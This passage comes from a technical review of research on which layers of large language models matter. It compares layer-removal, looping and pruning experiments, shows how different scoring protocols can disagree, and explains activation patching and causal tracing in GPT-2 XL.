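so each layer's contribution shrinks to $1/M$ of its size. About $M$ passes would bring the contributions back to full size, and Sun and colleagues did find that the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to $M$. They offer a different explanation, that some layers contribute only after others have prepared the stream, which a further pass makes possible. Adding the outputs in a single pass instead of averaging them would help to separate the two accounts.

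Skipping a given percentage of layers had similar effects in Llama2-13B and Llama2-70B, and Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B. Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to reordering. Pythia is one of the two model families in which Lad and colleagues found a U-shaped profile, so other models with that profile may not have middle layers as robust as Llama's.

Scores fell fastest on GSM8K, which contains school-level maths word problems, and on ARC, which contains science exam questions. When the layers ran in parallel, scores declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K. In one GSM8K problem, the parallel version of Llama2-7B correctly set up $16.50 \times 3$ but answered 50.50 instead of 49.50. Sun and colleagues conclude that mathematical and reasoning tasks depend more on the order of layers than tasks such as HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of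 a short passage.

### Order, representation and function

Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central layer did the most damage of the six treatments, and performance soon fell to the level of guessing. If the middle layers all computed the same function, this replacement would have changed nothing, so they can't be redundant in the sense of being interchangeable.

Replacing layers with copies does more harm than skipping them, apparently because adding nearly the same update repeatedly pushes the residual stream outside the range that later layers can use. Sun and colleagues compared the stream in Llama2-7B when five layers were skipped and when they were replaced with copies. After skipping, the similarities between the stream at different depths followed the same trend as in the intact model. With copies, the stream drifted further from its earlier states at each repetition,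 and its variance rose sharply in the last two layers. The gap between copying and skipping therefore partly reflects this drift, so it is not a measure of how specialised the layers are.

These experiments separate three properties that a single removal can't tell apart. Take two layers $a$ and $b$. Running $a$ first gives

$$h + f_a(h) + f_b(h + f_a(h))$$

and running $b$ first gives

$$h + f_b(h) + f_a(h + f_b(h))$$

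Two layers are tolerant to order if neither layer's output changes what the other adds, so that both orders give the same result. A shared representation is a weaker condition, which requires only that each layer can use a stream that comes from somewhere other than its usual predecessor. Distinct function means that $f_a$ and $f_b$ differ on the same input. A layer that marks the tense of a verb and a layer that marks whether the verb's subject is plural could have all three properties, because they could run in either order on the same kind of stream and neither could replace the other.

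The middle layers of Llama2-7B share a representation, tolerate some reordering and perform distinct functions. Layers with these properties could score low when removed one at a time, but so could layers that do nothing or duplicate one another. Lad and colleagues test order by swapping neighbouring layers, but this moves each layer by only one place.

### Cutting out a deep block

Gromov and colleagues were looking for the longest block of consecutive layers that an engineer could delete. For each block of $n$ layers, they measured the angle between the stream before it and the stream after it:

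$$d(h_l, h_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+n}}{\lVert h_l\rVert\,\lVert h_{l+n}\rVert}\right)$$

Gromov and colleagues took both vectors at the last token of each text, averaged the distance over many texts, and deleted the block with the smallest distance. In most models the smallest distances were in the deeper half. But blocks that included the last layer had distances at or near the maximum, so the team advises against ever dropping that layer.

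MMLU accuracy fell to chance only after 45–55% of the layers were removed from Llama-2 models, 35% from Mistral-7B, 25% from Phi-2 and 20% from first-generation Qwen models. A group of middle and late layers can therefore be unnecessary for this test, but its size varies more than twofold between model families.

These figures come from models healed on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. When the blocks with the smallest distance were removed, healing improved MMLU scores only modestly but greatly reduced the damage to next-token loss. Healing mattered much more for a simpler rule that deletes the deepest layers except the last, without measuring anything. This rule quickly ruined both accuracy and loss before healing, but afterwards it did almost as well as choosing blocks by distance.

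Gromov and colleagues infer that healing repairs the mismatch at the join rather than teaching the model new knowledge, which is plausible after so little training. But the healed scores then show what the remaining layers can do after adjusting. They don't show that the deleted layers did nothing in the original model. Sun and colleagues also found a limit to this adjustment when they fine-tuned Llama2-7B on ARC after skipping some of its layers. Fine-tuning helped if they had skipped fewer than 30% of the layers and made results worse if they had skipped more.

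Mathematics was again sensitive to layer removal. In Llama-2-70B, scores on GSM8K, and also on HellaSwag, began to fall as soon as the first layers were removed. One possible reason is that GSM8K requires a long written answer, in which small errors can build up. Gromov and colleagues checked this by having the model write out its reasoning on MMLU, and its accuracy still stayed level over a long range of layer removals. They conclude that the deeper layers matter for reasoning and the shallower ones for knowledge.

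This conclusion has two problems. The intact model scored only about 43% on the written version of MMLU, against 69% on the ordinary one, so its score had less room to fall. And Gromov and colleagues treat HellaSwag as a reasoning task, while Sun and colleagues contrasted it with reasoning tasks and found it relatively insensitive to layer order. Both observations may be right, since the two groups altered different layers in models of different sizes, but calling a task "reasoning" doesn't predict very well whether altering layers will lower its score.

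Csordás and colleagues later found that computations in the second half of the network depend very little on one another, although nearly all layers still matter for predicting the next token. The damage from removing several of these later layers should therefore mainly be the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that Qwen-2.5 models also under-use their depth across different sizes, kinds of training and levels of task difficulty, but cautions that its measures are somewhat unstable.

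### Every block of Qwen3-8B

Gromov and colleagues chose their blocks by angle, so their results don't show what would happen with the others. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, tested every block in Qwen3-8B. The model has 36 layers, which makes $36 \times 37 / 2 = 666$ possible blocks. For each block, they ran the model once with the block removed and once with the stream passing through it twice in a row. They measured accuracy on six subject areas of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

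Two boundaries stood out, at layers 6 and 25. Accuracy collapsed whenever a skipped or repeated block combined layers from before and after layer 6. Skipping blocks was harmful before layer 25 but made little difference after it. Repeating layers 18 to 22, just past the midpoint, gave the largest improvement. Westerhoff and colleagues found the same two boundaries when they compared the provisional next-token predictions at different depths, although they describe the match as correlational and limited to one model and one benchmark.

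The damage is greatest early on, continues through the middle and nearly disappears towards the end, so the profile is not a U. The late part is consistent with Gromov and colleagues' finding that deep layers are the easiest to delete without hurting multiple-choice accuracy. It conflicts with Chen and Wei's finding that removing a layer from Qwen2.5-72B or Llama-3.3-70B did more damage the later the layer came. Much of this conflict may be due to the different scores, since Chen and Wei measured perplexity rather than accuracy. If the last quarter of the network mostly sharpens a prediction already formed in earlier layers, removing those layers will hurt perplexity much more than accuracy. Nobody has yet run the complete sweep on one model with both scores.

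Westerhoff and colleagues then reproduced another group's method, which allows a different combination of skipped and repeated layers for each question. They call each combination a program. On their easiest set of maths questions, Qwen3-8B solved 48.2% with its layers in the normal order, and a search found a working program for 88.5%. This comparison favours the search, which makes many attempts at each question and has access to the right answer. A fairer comparison gives both methods five attempts per question. Averaged over six models, the five best fixed programs solved 43% of test questions, and five sampled answers from the unaltered models solved 37%.

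Applying the same program to every question clearly helped only Qwen3-32B, and that gain came from making the model answer before it hit a 50-token limit. When a program corrected a wrong answer with at least two edits, undoing one of them broke the correction 45–67% of the time, depending on the model. This is further evidence that testing changes one at a time doesn't predict their combined effect.

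### Running the middle twice

A blog report prompted Westerhoff and colleagues to try repeating layers. Its writer had topped a public leaderboard in 2024 by repeating seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B, without any training. In a follow-up, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, dnhkng repeated every possible block of layers in the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B. Scores rose when the repeated block was in the middle and fell when it was near either end.

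The size of the gains is uncertain because the search used only 16 maths questions and 16 questions about emotional situations. On those, the best single block to repeat was layers 24 to 34, with a combined gain of 0.21. dnhkng then retested the leading candidates on 120 and 139 questions and kept those with the best trade-off between score and size. None of these gained more than 0.13. Repeating layers 26 to 33 gained 0.129, and repeating layer 33 alone gained 0.112. dnhkng interprets this as a small circuit around layers 30 to 34 that performs a complete operation. But if repeating one layer gives 87% of the gain, the case for a multi-layer unit is weak.

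Other groups found that plain repetition usually does harm. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, tested every possible block in Gemma 2 2B with a loop count of three, and every one lowered accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, looped a middle block six times and saw average accuracy over 16 tasks fall by 17.7 points. Their remedy is to shrink each step. If $g(x)$ is the output of the block for input $x$, they run it $K$ times with

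$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{1}{K}\left(g(x_k) - x_k\right)$$

so that all $K$ passes together add about as much to the stream as one normal pass. This is the same shrinking that happens when Sun and colleagues average parallel layers.

With smaller steps like these, Chen and colleagues improved Qwen3-4B-Instruct by 2.6 points on MMLU-Pro and gained more than 0.3 points in 60% of 45 combinations of model and benchmark. The looped block has to be short. In a 28-layer Qwen3 model, looping four middle layers raised average accuracy by 0.55 points, looping six lowered it by 0.82, and looping all 28 lowered it by 27.7. Lys and colleagues instead averaged the looped states with earlier ones, which at best raised Gemma 2 2B's score on WinoGrande from 68.75% to 69.53%. The standard error was 1.3 points, so this gain could easily be chance. Random noise of the same size lowered the score only to 68.51%,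 which suggests that the averaged loop disturbed the model very little.

The studies agree more on which layers to repeat than on how much repeating them helps. Lys and colleagues place the best blocks at a relative depth of roughly 0.4 to 0.6, and Chen and colleagues at 0.45 to 0.60. Layers 18 to 22 of Qwen3-8B and layers 26 to 33 of Qwen3.5-27B are in or very near the same range. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that the third and fourth of six four-layer blocks were usually the best to loop, though those models had some training with the loop.

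Chen and colleagues argue that a middle layer is safe to repeat for the same reason that it is safe to delete. The sweep of Qwen3-8B doesn't support this, because the layers the model could skip came after layer 25, while the block it gained most from repeating was in a region where skipping did harm. A layer can be run twice because its input and output are similar enough in kind, but that similarity doesn't show whether the model needs the layer.

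Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, ran a more demanding test of repetition in Qwen3-8B. They ran a block of nine layers twice, choosing the block by its performance on text separate from the benchmarks. Accuracy went from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K ($p = 0.06$) and from 76.0% to 76.6% on MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems ($p = 0.74$). Neither gain is statistically significant, though the model evidently still works when a quarter of its layers are repeated. The loop adds about 25% to the compute needed for each token. Qwen3-14B, which took about 1.3 times as long to run as the looped model, scored significantly higher on MATH-500.

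## How the profile changes with the task, the prompt and the score

Westerhoff and colleagues may disagree with Chen and Wei about the last layers because they used different scores, but they also used different models. Isolating the effect of the score requires removing the same layers from the same model and changing only the scoring. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*. They removed one layer at a time and tested each altered model on MMLU under three protocols.

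### Ranking answers and writing them

Two of the protocols are forms of likelihood scoring, in which the model never writes anything. In its usual form, the tester takes each supplied answer $c$, made up of tokens $c_1$ to $c_n$, and computes how probable the model finds it after the question $q$:

$$s(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(c_i \mid q, c_1, \ldots, c_{i-1})$$

The answer with the highest $s(c)$ counts as the model's choice. Song and colleagues use one version that compares the answer options and another that scores a continuation token by token. In their third protocol, generation scoring, the model writes freely until it reaches a final answer, and each new token depends on the ones it has already written.

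The protocols can disagree even when the answer is a single letter. Suppose that removing a layer changes a model's next-token probabilities like this (the numbers are invented):

| Next token | Intact model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| A (the right answer) | 70% | 4% |
| B | 10% | 2% |
| C | 10% | 2% |
| D | 10% | 2% |
| All other tokens together | 0% | 90% |

The altered model still ranks A above B, C and D, so likelihood scoring shows no damage. If any other token has a probability above A's 4%, a model that always writes its most probable token will not write A and will fail the question. The loss on the right answer has risen from 0.36 to 3.2 nats. The same removal can therefore look harmless, fatal or moderately bad, depending on the score.

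Under both versions of likelihood scoring on MMLU, accuracy fell mainly when Song and colleagues removed the earliest layers, so the profile was high only at the start. Under generation scoring, accuracy also fell substantially when they removed middle and deep layers. They conclude that likelihood tests underestimate how fragile a pruned model is, and that multi-step reasoning needs the full depth of the network. Their data support the first conclusion well, but the second needs more evidence, because a model can also fail a generation test by giving its answer in a form that the grading program doesn't recognise, and they don't count such failures separately.

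Scores based on probabilities can show that layers beyond the early ones are important. Perplexity, for example, showed damage rising with depth after layer 0 in Chen and Wei's models and peaking at layer 11 of 30 in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*. Ranking a few fixed options hides damage in the later layers because it ignores how much probability has moved to everything else.

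### From commonsense to arithmetic

Song and colleagues then changed the task. Besides the commonsense test HellaSwag and the word problems of GSM8K, they used MathQA, a set of multiple-choice maths problems, and key-value retrieval, where the model must find the value for a given key.

| Task | Model | Scoring | Where removal hurt | Largest drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Llama-3.1-8B | Likelihood | Early layers | 30 |
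| MathQA | Llama-3.1-8B | Likelihood | Early and middle layers | 6 |
| Key-value retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B | Likelihood | First few layers | 80 |
| Key-value retrieval | LLaMA-1 7B | Likelihood | First two layers; less at 8 and 10 | 60 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | Generation | Layers 6, 23 and 35 | Over 50 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | Generation | Early and middle layers | About 60 or more |

Song and colleagues conclude from this that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. But in most of these comparisons, the task and the scoring method change together. Every knowledge and retrieval result comes from likelihood scoring, and every GSM8K result from generation. MathQA is the only mathematical task with likelihood scoring, and there the damage was small everywhere. The Llama results on GSM8K also don't fit the conclusion well, since Song and colleagues describe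 that model's reasoning as most sensitive to shallow and middle layers, with the deeper layers playing a stabilising role.

The profile of Qwen3-8B on GSM8K has isolated spikes. They stayed in place when the prompt contained four worked examples instead of one, although the intact model scored higher with four. Song and colleagues list layers 6, 23 and 35 (relative depths of about 0.17, 0.64 and 0.97) as intermediate layers, although layer 35 is the last of the model's 36. Westerhoff and colleagues also found a boundary at layer 6 in the same model, but their multiple-choice test showed no comparable sensitivity near the end of the model.

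Within layer 35, removing one attention head could lower the score by about 60 points, while removing most of the others hardly changed it. Heads that share keys and values had similar effects when removed. Song and colleagues call the heads with large effects reasoning heads, but the layer's position limits what that name can mean. Layer 35 is the last layer, so its output goes only to the unembedding. Removing the layer can affect the rest of the solution only by changing which token the model writes next. A head there can still retrieve a number from earlier in the text, but no later layer can process that number.

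The content of the prompt seems to matter more than the number of examples. When Llama-3.1-8B answered science questions, removing a layer did less damage if the prompt included supporting evidence, especially in the middle and deeper layers. This may be because the evidence gives the right answer a larger lead over the alternatives. If removing a layer lowers that lead by 2 logits, the model still answers correctly when the lead was 6, but not when it was 1. The same reduction in the lead can therefore produce different accuracy profiles on easy and hard versions of one task.

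### How small errors add up

There is a duller explanation for the importance of the middle layers under generation scoring, which is that long answers magnify small errors. Suppose each token is right with probability $p$, errors are independent, and any wrong token ruins the solution. A solution of $n$ tokens then survives with probability $p^n$:

| Chance that each token is right | 1 token | 20 tokens | 200 tokens |
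|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 98% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 99.5% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 82% | 13% |

If removing any one middle layer leaves each token right 99% of the time, the damage looks flat and close to zero on a one-token test, but accuracy collapses for every middle layer on a 200-token solution. Small, uniform damage can therefore look like a strong dependence on the middle layers. Small differences between layers also grow with length. Two layers whose removal leaves per-token accuracy at 99.9% and 99.5% differ by 0.4 points on one token but by 45 points over 200 tokens, which would be enough to create a spike in the profile.

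These assumptions are too pessimistic. Much of a written solution can be worded differently without harm, and a model can notice and correct a mistake. Song and colleagues also report that Qwen3-8B was more robust with its thinking mode on than with it off. Thinking mode produces longer texts, so it should have been less robust if every error made the final answer wrong.

A better test would give the altered model a correct solution up to some point and check only its next token. If the damage is small and uniform, the error rate per token should be about the same whichever middle layer is removed and whatever kind of token comes next. If certain layers do the arithmetic, removing them should cause errors mainly where the next token is the result of a calculation. Another control is to have the model copy a long passage, such as 200 tokens, which needs no reasoning. If the errors simply accumulate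 with length, copying should suffer as much as mathematics.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, came close to the first of these controls. They gave models 200 prompts such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", allowed only the digits 0 to 9 as answers, and checked the first answer token. Models therefore didn't have to write long text and couldn't fail by using the wrong format. Removing layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still greatly reduced both the accuracy and the probability of the right digit. Removing layers in the same region also reduced accuracy on GSM8K. The dependence on the middle layers is therefore real for this model and simple arithmetic, although long solutions may exaggerate it.

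That doesn't settle the MMLU result, because nobody has applied the same control to it. The stable accuracy that Gromov and colleagues found on a written version of MMLU doesn't settle it either, because they had healed their model first. Song and colleagues tested their altered models without retraining, so accumulated errors or badly formatted answers could still account for part of their MMLU result.

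### Fluent text with wrong sums

The same study removed single layers from three instruction-tuned models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared the effects on GSM8K mathematics problems, programming and summarisation. Accuracy on mathematics and programming dropped sharply at a few layers, whose positions differed between models and tasks, while summaries stayed largely stable. This is some evidence against the explanation that errors accumulate during generation, since a summary is also generated text. But summarisation is a more lenient test, because an odd word can do little harm to a summary, unlike a wrong digit in a calculation.

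Shrestha and colleagues also assessed fluency by measuring how much the altered models repeated four-token sequences. Repetition rose most when they removed early or late layers. The sharp drops in mathematics and programming scores mostly came from removing other layers, which left the text fluent in Qwen and Llama. In Mistral, removing layer 24 caused a spike in repetition without lowering task scores, because the model gave a valid answer before repeating itself. One model can therefore have a U-shaped profile for fluency and isolated spikes for arithmetic.

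Retraining does not remove the difference between the kinds of test. After Shrestha and colleagues had removed 25% of the layers from Llama and fine-tuned it on answers written by the intact model, it kept nearly 90% of its original accuracy on classification benchmarks, which use likelihood scoring, and 63.4% on generation benchmarks. They then gave the pruned models a more favourable chance by training all their weights on GSM8K solutions:

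| Model | GSM8K, intact | Pruned | Pruned and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |

Training restored most of the accuracy that Llama and Qwen had lost, so a large part of the initial collapse occurred because the models had not adapted to the missing layers. The remaining loss may reflect abilities that this amount of training couldn't restore.

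### The same layers after different training

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, tested whether further training changes which layers are important. They used four variants each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, one trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model (distillation), and one trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They zeroed each layer in turn and tested the models on 1,000 GSM8K problems and on MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems.

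The same layers stood out in all four variants and on both tests: layer 23 of 28 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 of 32 in Llama. Removing them reduced accuracy by 60–80%. Removing layer 1 from Qwen, or either of the first two layers from Llama, left the model unable to write coherent text. Some of Llama's final layers were also sensitive. The isolated spikes in the interior, though, are the most distinctive feature of the profile.

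Two sample answers show arithmetic errors after a layer is removed. Asked how long it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes, Qwen without layer 23 correctly worked out a speed of 0.4 pages per minute, but gave 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Llama without layer 15 gave 20/8 as 4 instead of 2.5, then correctly multiplied 120 by 4. Both answers were fluent and used a sound method. Two answers are weak evidence, but the errors are consistent with a loss of arithmetic ability, and the first-token test found the same weakness in Llama.

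Removing the attention and feed-forward sublayers separately showed that the critical layers differ in which sublayers matter. In layer 23 of Qwen and layer 15 of Llama, both sublayers contributed to the damage, but in layer 18 of Llama, nearly all of it came from the feed-forward sublayer. Layer 23 of Qwen also matters for tasks other than mathematics. Shrestha and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, found that removing it from the instruction-tuned model caused many unmatched parentheses in computer code.

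On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, Nepal and colleagues found no critical layers, and the largest drop from removing a single layer was 10–30%. This range presumably excludes layers whose removal prevents coherent writing. The models wrote their answers in this test, so scoring by generation does not by itself produce large spikes in the middle layers. The result therefore partly separates the effect of the task from the effect of the scoring method, which Song and colleagues' results by task could not do.

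Two differences between the tests still favour TriviaQA. Its answers are usually shorter, so there are fewer tokens that can go wrong. The grading is also lenient, because an answer counts as right if the correct name appears anywhere in it. A fairer comparison would use factual questions whose answers are as long as a GSM8K solution and must get several facts right.

Nepal and colleagues tentatively suggest that these critical layers matter because they relate different kinds of token, such as numbers and operators. They took one long prompt per task, grouped its tokens by the similarity of their vectors at layer 0 and at each later layer, and measured how well the groupings matched. For mathematics, the match fell sharply around layers 20–25 in Qwen and 13–18 in Llama, the regions that contain the critical layers, but it hardly fell for TriviaQA. They call the analysis exploratory.

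There is firmer evidence that further training leaves the critical layers in place, and a swap test also supports this. In a distilled Llama-3.1-8B, Song and colleagues replaced one layer's attention output matrix with the base model's. This lowered the GSM8K score by at most about 6 points, far less than removing a whole layer did. That matrix therefore seems to do much the same job in both models.

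### Damage to interpretable features

*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, August 2026) reports a profile that is highest in the middle, but this profile does not measure the effect of removing a layer. The experiment used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a residual vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers can often interpret these features. Gupte and colleagues set half of the individual weights throughout Gemma-2-2b to zero, then tested whether autoencoders trained on the intact model still worked at each of its 26 layers.

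They used three methods of choosing weights. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda and SparseGPT also take account of the inputs those weights receive. Averaged over the methods and eight measures, the loss of quality was greatest in layers 9–17. Separate measures give a less tidy picture. The table converts some of their results into percentage losses:

| Measure | Pruning method | Layers 0–8 | Layers 9–17 | Layers 18–25 |
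|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | Magnitude | 6% | 11% | 13% |
| Share of variance explained | SparseGPT | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| Removing a false association | Magnitude | 34% | 57% | 18% |
| Removing a false association | SparseGPT | 22% | 31% | 7% |
| Affecting only the intended concept | Magnitude | 31% | 79% | 83% |
| Affecting only the intended concept | SparseGPT | 27% | 39% | 20% |

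The last two measures test whether switching off chosen features still has the intended effect, such as removing a learned association between gender and profession. The middle layers degrade most under SparseGPT on all three measures, but under magnitude pruning the late layers do slightly worse than the middle on two of them.

This cannot be treated as a profile of layer importance, because Gupte and colleagues prune the whole model at once, so the vectors at layer 12 reflect the damage from every earlier layer as well as its own. They found that the pruning within the middle layers disturbed the vectors least, and they attribute the poor results there to damage from earlier layers. In a removal experiment, that damage would count toward the early layers that caused it.

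Their remedy, which prunes the early layers lightly and the middle and late layers more heavily, fits this interpretation. At the same average sparsity, it lowered perplexity from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT. The gain came from pruning the early layers less, though all four perplexities are high, so none of the pruned models is good. Damage that peaks in the middle is therefore compatible with a model that depends most on its early layers.

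### Samples and single prompts

Large effects are more likely than small ones to recur across samples. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 1.6 points for 1,000 questions and 3.5 points for 200. Drops of 60–80% in mathematics are far larger than this, and Nepal and colleagues found them on two separate sets of problems. They also split MATH500 into five difficulty levels and seven subject categories, and the same layers stood out in every group. The groups average only about 70 to 100 problems, with standard errors of 5 or 6 points, so smaller differences between them could be noise.

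Rankings of the less prominent layers are much less reliable. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) scores the layers of a 24-layer model by path patching, a form of activation patching that follows particular routes through the network. It selects the seven most important layers for each of four datasets, and only layers 0, 1 and 2 are in all four selections. On average, the selections for two datasets share 39.5% of the distinct layers they contain between them, or about four of the seven layers in each.

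The study takes this as evidence that the important layers depend on the task. But if every selection contained layers 0–2 and four other layers chosen at random, the average overlap would be about 37%. Beyond the first three layers, then, the selections for different datasets overlap hardly more than chance would predict. The important layers may differ between datasets, or the scores may be too noisy to rank the layers after the first three. Repeating the selection on a second sample from the same dataset would show which. The opposition between layers that matter when removed and layers that change in fine-tuning is a coarser pattern that does hold across tasks. Abbes and colleagues found it on most of their tasks, for transformers of up to 14 billion parameters.

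These studies plot averages over many prompts, and an average can have a shape that no single prompt has. Take an invented 12-layer model in which every prompt depends on layer 0, layer 11 and one layer in between, and suppose that the layer in between differs from prompt to prompt:

| Rise in loss (nats) | Layer 0 | Layers 1 to 10 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 3.0 | 3.0 at one layer, 0 at the others | 3.0 |
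| Average over prompts | 3.0 | 0.3 at each layer | 3.0 |

Every prompt has a middle layer that matters as much as the first and the last, but because that layer varies between prompts, the average is high only at the two ends and the middle looks nearly dispensable. Averaging can also hide a U. If removing the last layer raises the loss by 1 nat on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 nat on the other half, the average change is zero. KL divergence from the intact model's output would still show the damage.

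If removing one layer wipes out most of a model's correct answers in mathematics, most of those problems must depend on that layer. The flat profile on TriviaQA is more ambiguous, because different questions could depend on different layers. If each of 28 removals made a model fail a different tenth of the questions it had answered correctly, those questions would depend on an average of 2.8 layers each, although no layer would look critical. Some answers would change even without a removal, since Nepal and colleagues let the models choose their tokens partly at random. Recording which questions the model fails after each removal, over several runs, would distinguish these random changes from dependence on a layer.

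Accuracy floors also distort profiles. On a test with four options, a model that has lost all relevant ability still scores about 25%. If removing layer 0 raises the loss by 8 nats and removing the last layer raises it by 2, both may reduce accuracy to 25%. The accuracy profile then looks like a balanced U, while the loss profile has a much taller peak at the start. A U in the loss profile can also be absent from the accuracy profile if removing the last layer shifts probabilities without changing the top answer.

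Floors also make it misleading to compare raw drops between tasks. If $A_0$ is the intact model's accuracy, $A_k$ its accuracy without layer $k$ and $A_g$ the accuracy of guessing, the share of real ability lost is

$$\frac{A_0 - A_k}{A_0 - A_g}$$

On a four-option test, where guessing scores about 25%, a fall from 65% to 45% is half of what a model can lose before it is only guessing. On GSM8K, where guessing scores almost nothing, a fall from 80% to 60% is only a quarter. Llama-3.1-8B's largest drop on MathQA was 6 points. If the removal that caused this drop reduced the model to guessing, the intact model scored only 6 points above guessing, and its whole profile had to fit into that range.

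The same correction applies to the benchmarks that Shrestha and colleagues used after retraining. Guessing would score about 32% on average on their seven classification tests, two of which have only two options. If the intact model averaged 70%, a retrained model that kept 90% of that score would average 63%, and would keep 82% of the intact model's advantage over guessing. On that measure, the gap between classification and generation would shrink from about 27 points to about 18.

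## Patching activations on individual prompts

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one detail to look for the internal vectors that carry this detail to the answer. It is narrower than removing a layer, which takes away everything the layer contributes, whether or not the answer needs it. It also examines individual prompts, whereas an average over many prompts can hide the layers that a single prompt depends on.

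### Three runs of the model

Take the prompts "France has its capital in the city of" and "Italy has its capital in the city of", and suppose that each country's name is a single token. The experimenter runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt about France, and the experimenter saves its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the prompt about Italy.
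3. In the patched run, the model reads the prompt about Italy again, but at one layer and one token the experimenter overwrites its vector with the saved one. Everything after that point runs as usual.

A convenient measure of the answer is $D$, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The share of the answer that the patch recovers is

$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

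If $D$ is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, then $R = 6/8 = 0.75$.

### Why both ends come out high

Some values of $R$ in residual stream patching follow from the model's design. Before layer 0, the two runs differ only in the vector for the country. Copying that vector makes the corrupted run identical to the clean one, so $R = 1$ at the country token and $R = 0$ at every other token. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the last token's vector alone, so copying that vector gives $R = 1$ and copying any other gives $R = 0$.

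In between, attention moves information from the country to the last token, and the shares depend on the model. The table uses invented numbers for a model with six layers:

| Tokens patched | Before layer 0 | Before 1 | Before 2 | Before 3 | Before 4 | Before 5 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| A token in between | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
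| Last token | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Best single token | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| All tokens together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The row for the best single token is U-shaped, but its high ends aren't evidence that the first and last layers matter. They would be just as high in a model with random weights, as long as the two prompts gave different outputs. The dip means only that no single token carries the whole difference at that depth. Patching all the tokens recovers the whole difference at every depth, because the complete stream at one depth determines all later computation. In real models, the tokens' shares don't have to add up to 1, and a single share can exceed 1, so the dip may not appear.

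Patching the output of an attention or MLP sublayer carries no such guarantee. If the experimenter copies only the layer 0 MLP output at the country's token, the residual stream there still contains the embedding of "Italy" and the attention output computed from it. The last MLP's output is one of $2L + 1$ terms that add up to the final vector (97 terms in a 48-layer model), and its share could be large or close to zero. A U-shaped profile of sublayer outputs would therefore be a real finding about the model.

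### Tracing facts in GPT-2 XL

The best-known use of patching is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where a model recalls facts. They took 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it continues with "Seattle". They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens instead of swapping in another subject. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored clean vectors one at a time.

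Restoring activations had a strong effect at two sites. The late site is the last token in the last layers, where full recovery is guaranteed, and Meng and colleagues call this effect unsurprising. The early site is the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring the residual vector there at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, or 47% of the drop caused by the noise.

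The subject's effect can be greatest after the embedding without contradicting the guarantee, because "Space Needle" is several tokens long and the noise affects all of them. Restoring the embedding of the last token brings back only part of the name. A few layers later, attention may have gathered the rest of the name into that token. Part of the rise towards layer 15 may therefore come from assembling the name rather than recalling the fact.

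Meng and colleagues then patched sublayer outputs. Restoring a single output had a negligible effect, so they restored the outputs of ten consecutive layers at once. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, with a peak around layer 17, while restoring attention outputs raised it by only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more, with a peak around layer 32. The MLP profile at the subject is thus highest in the middle layers. The ten-layer window biases the profile slightly toward this shape, because it is cut off at the edges of the model and covers only five or six layers there. But in a 48-layer model the cut-off affects only the first four and last five positions, so it can't explain a peak at layer 17.

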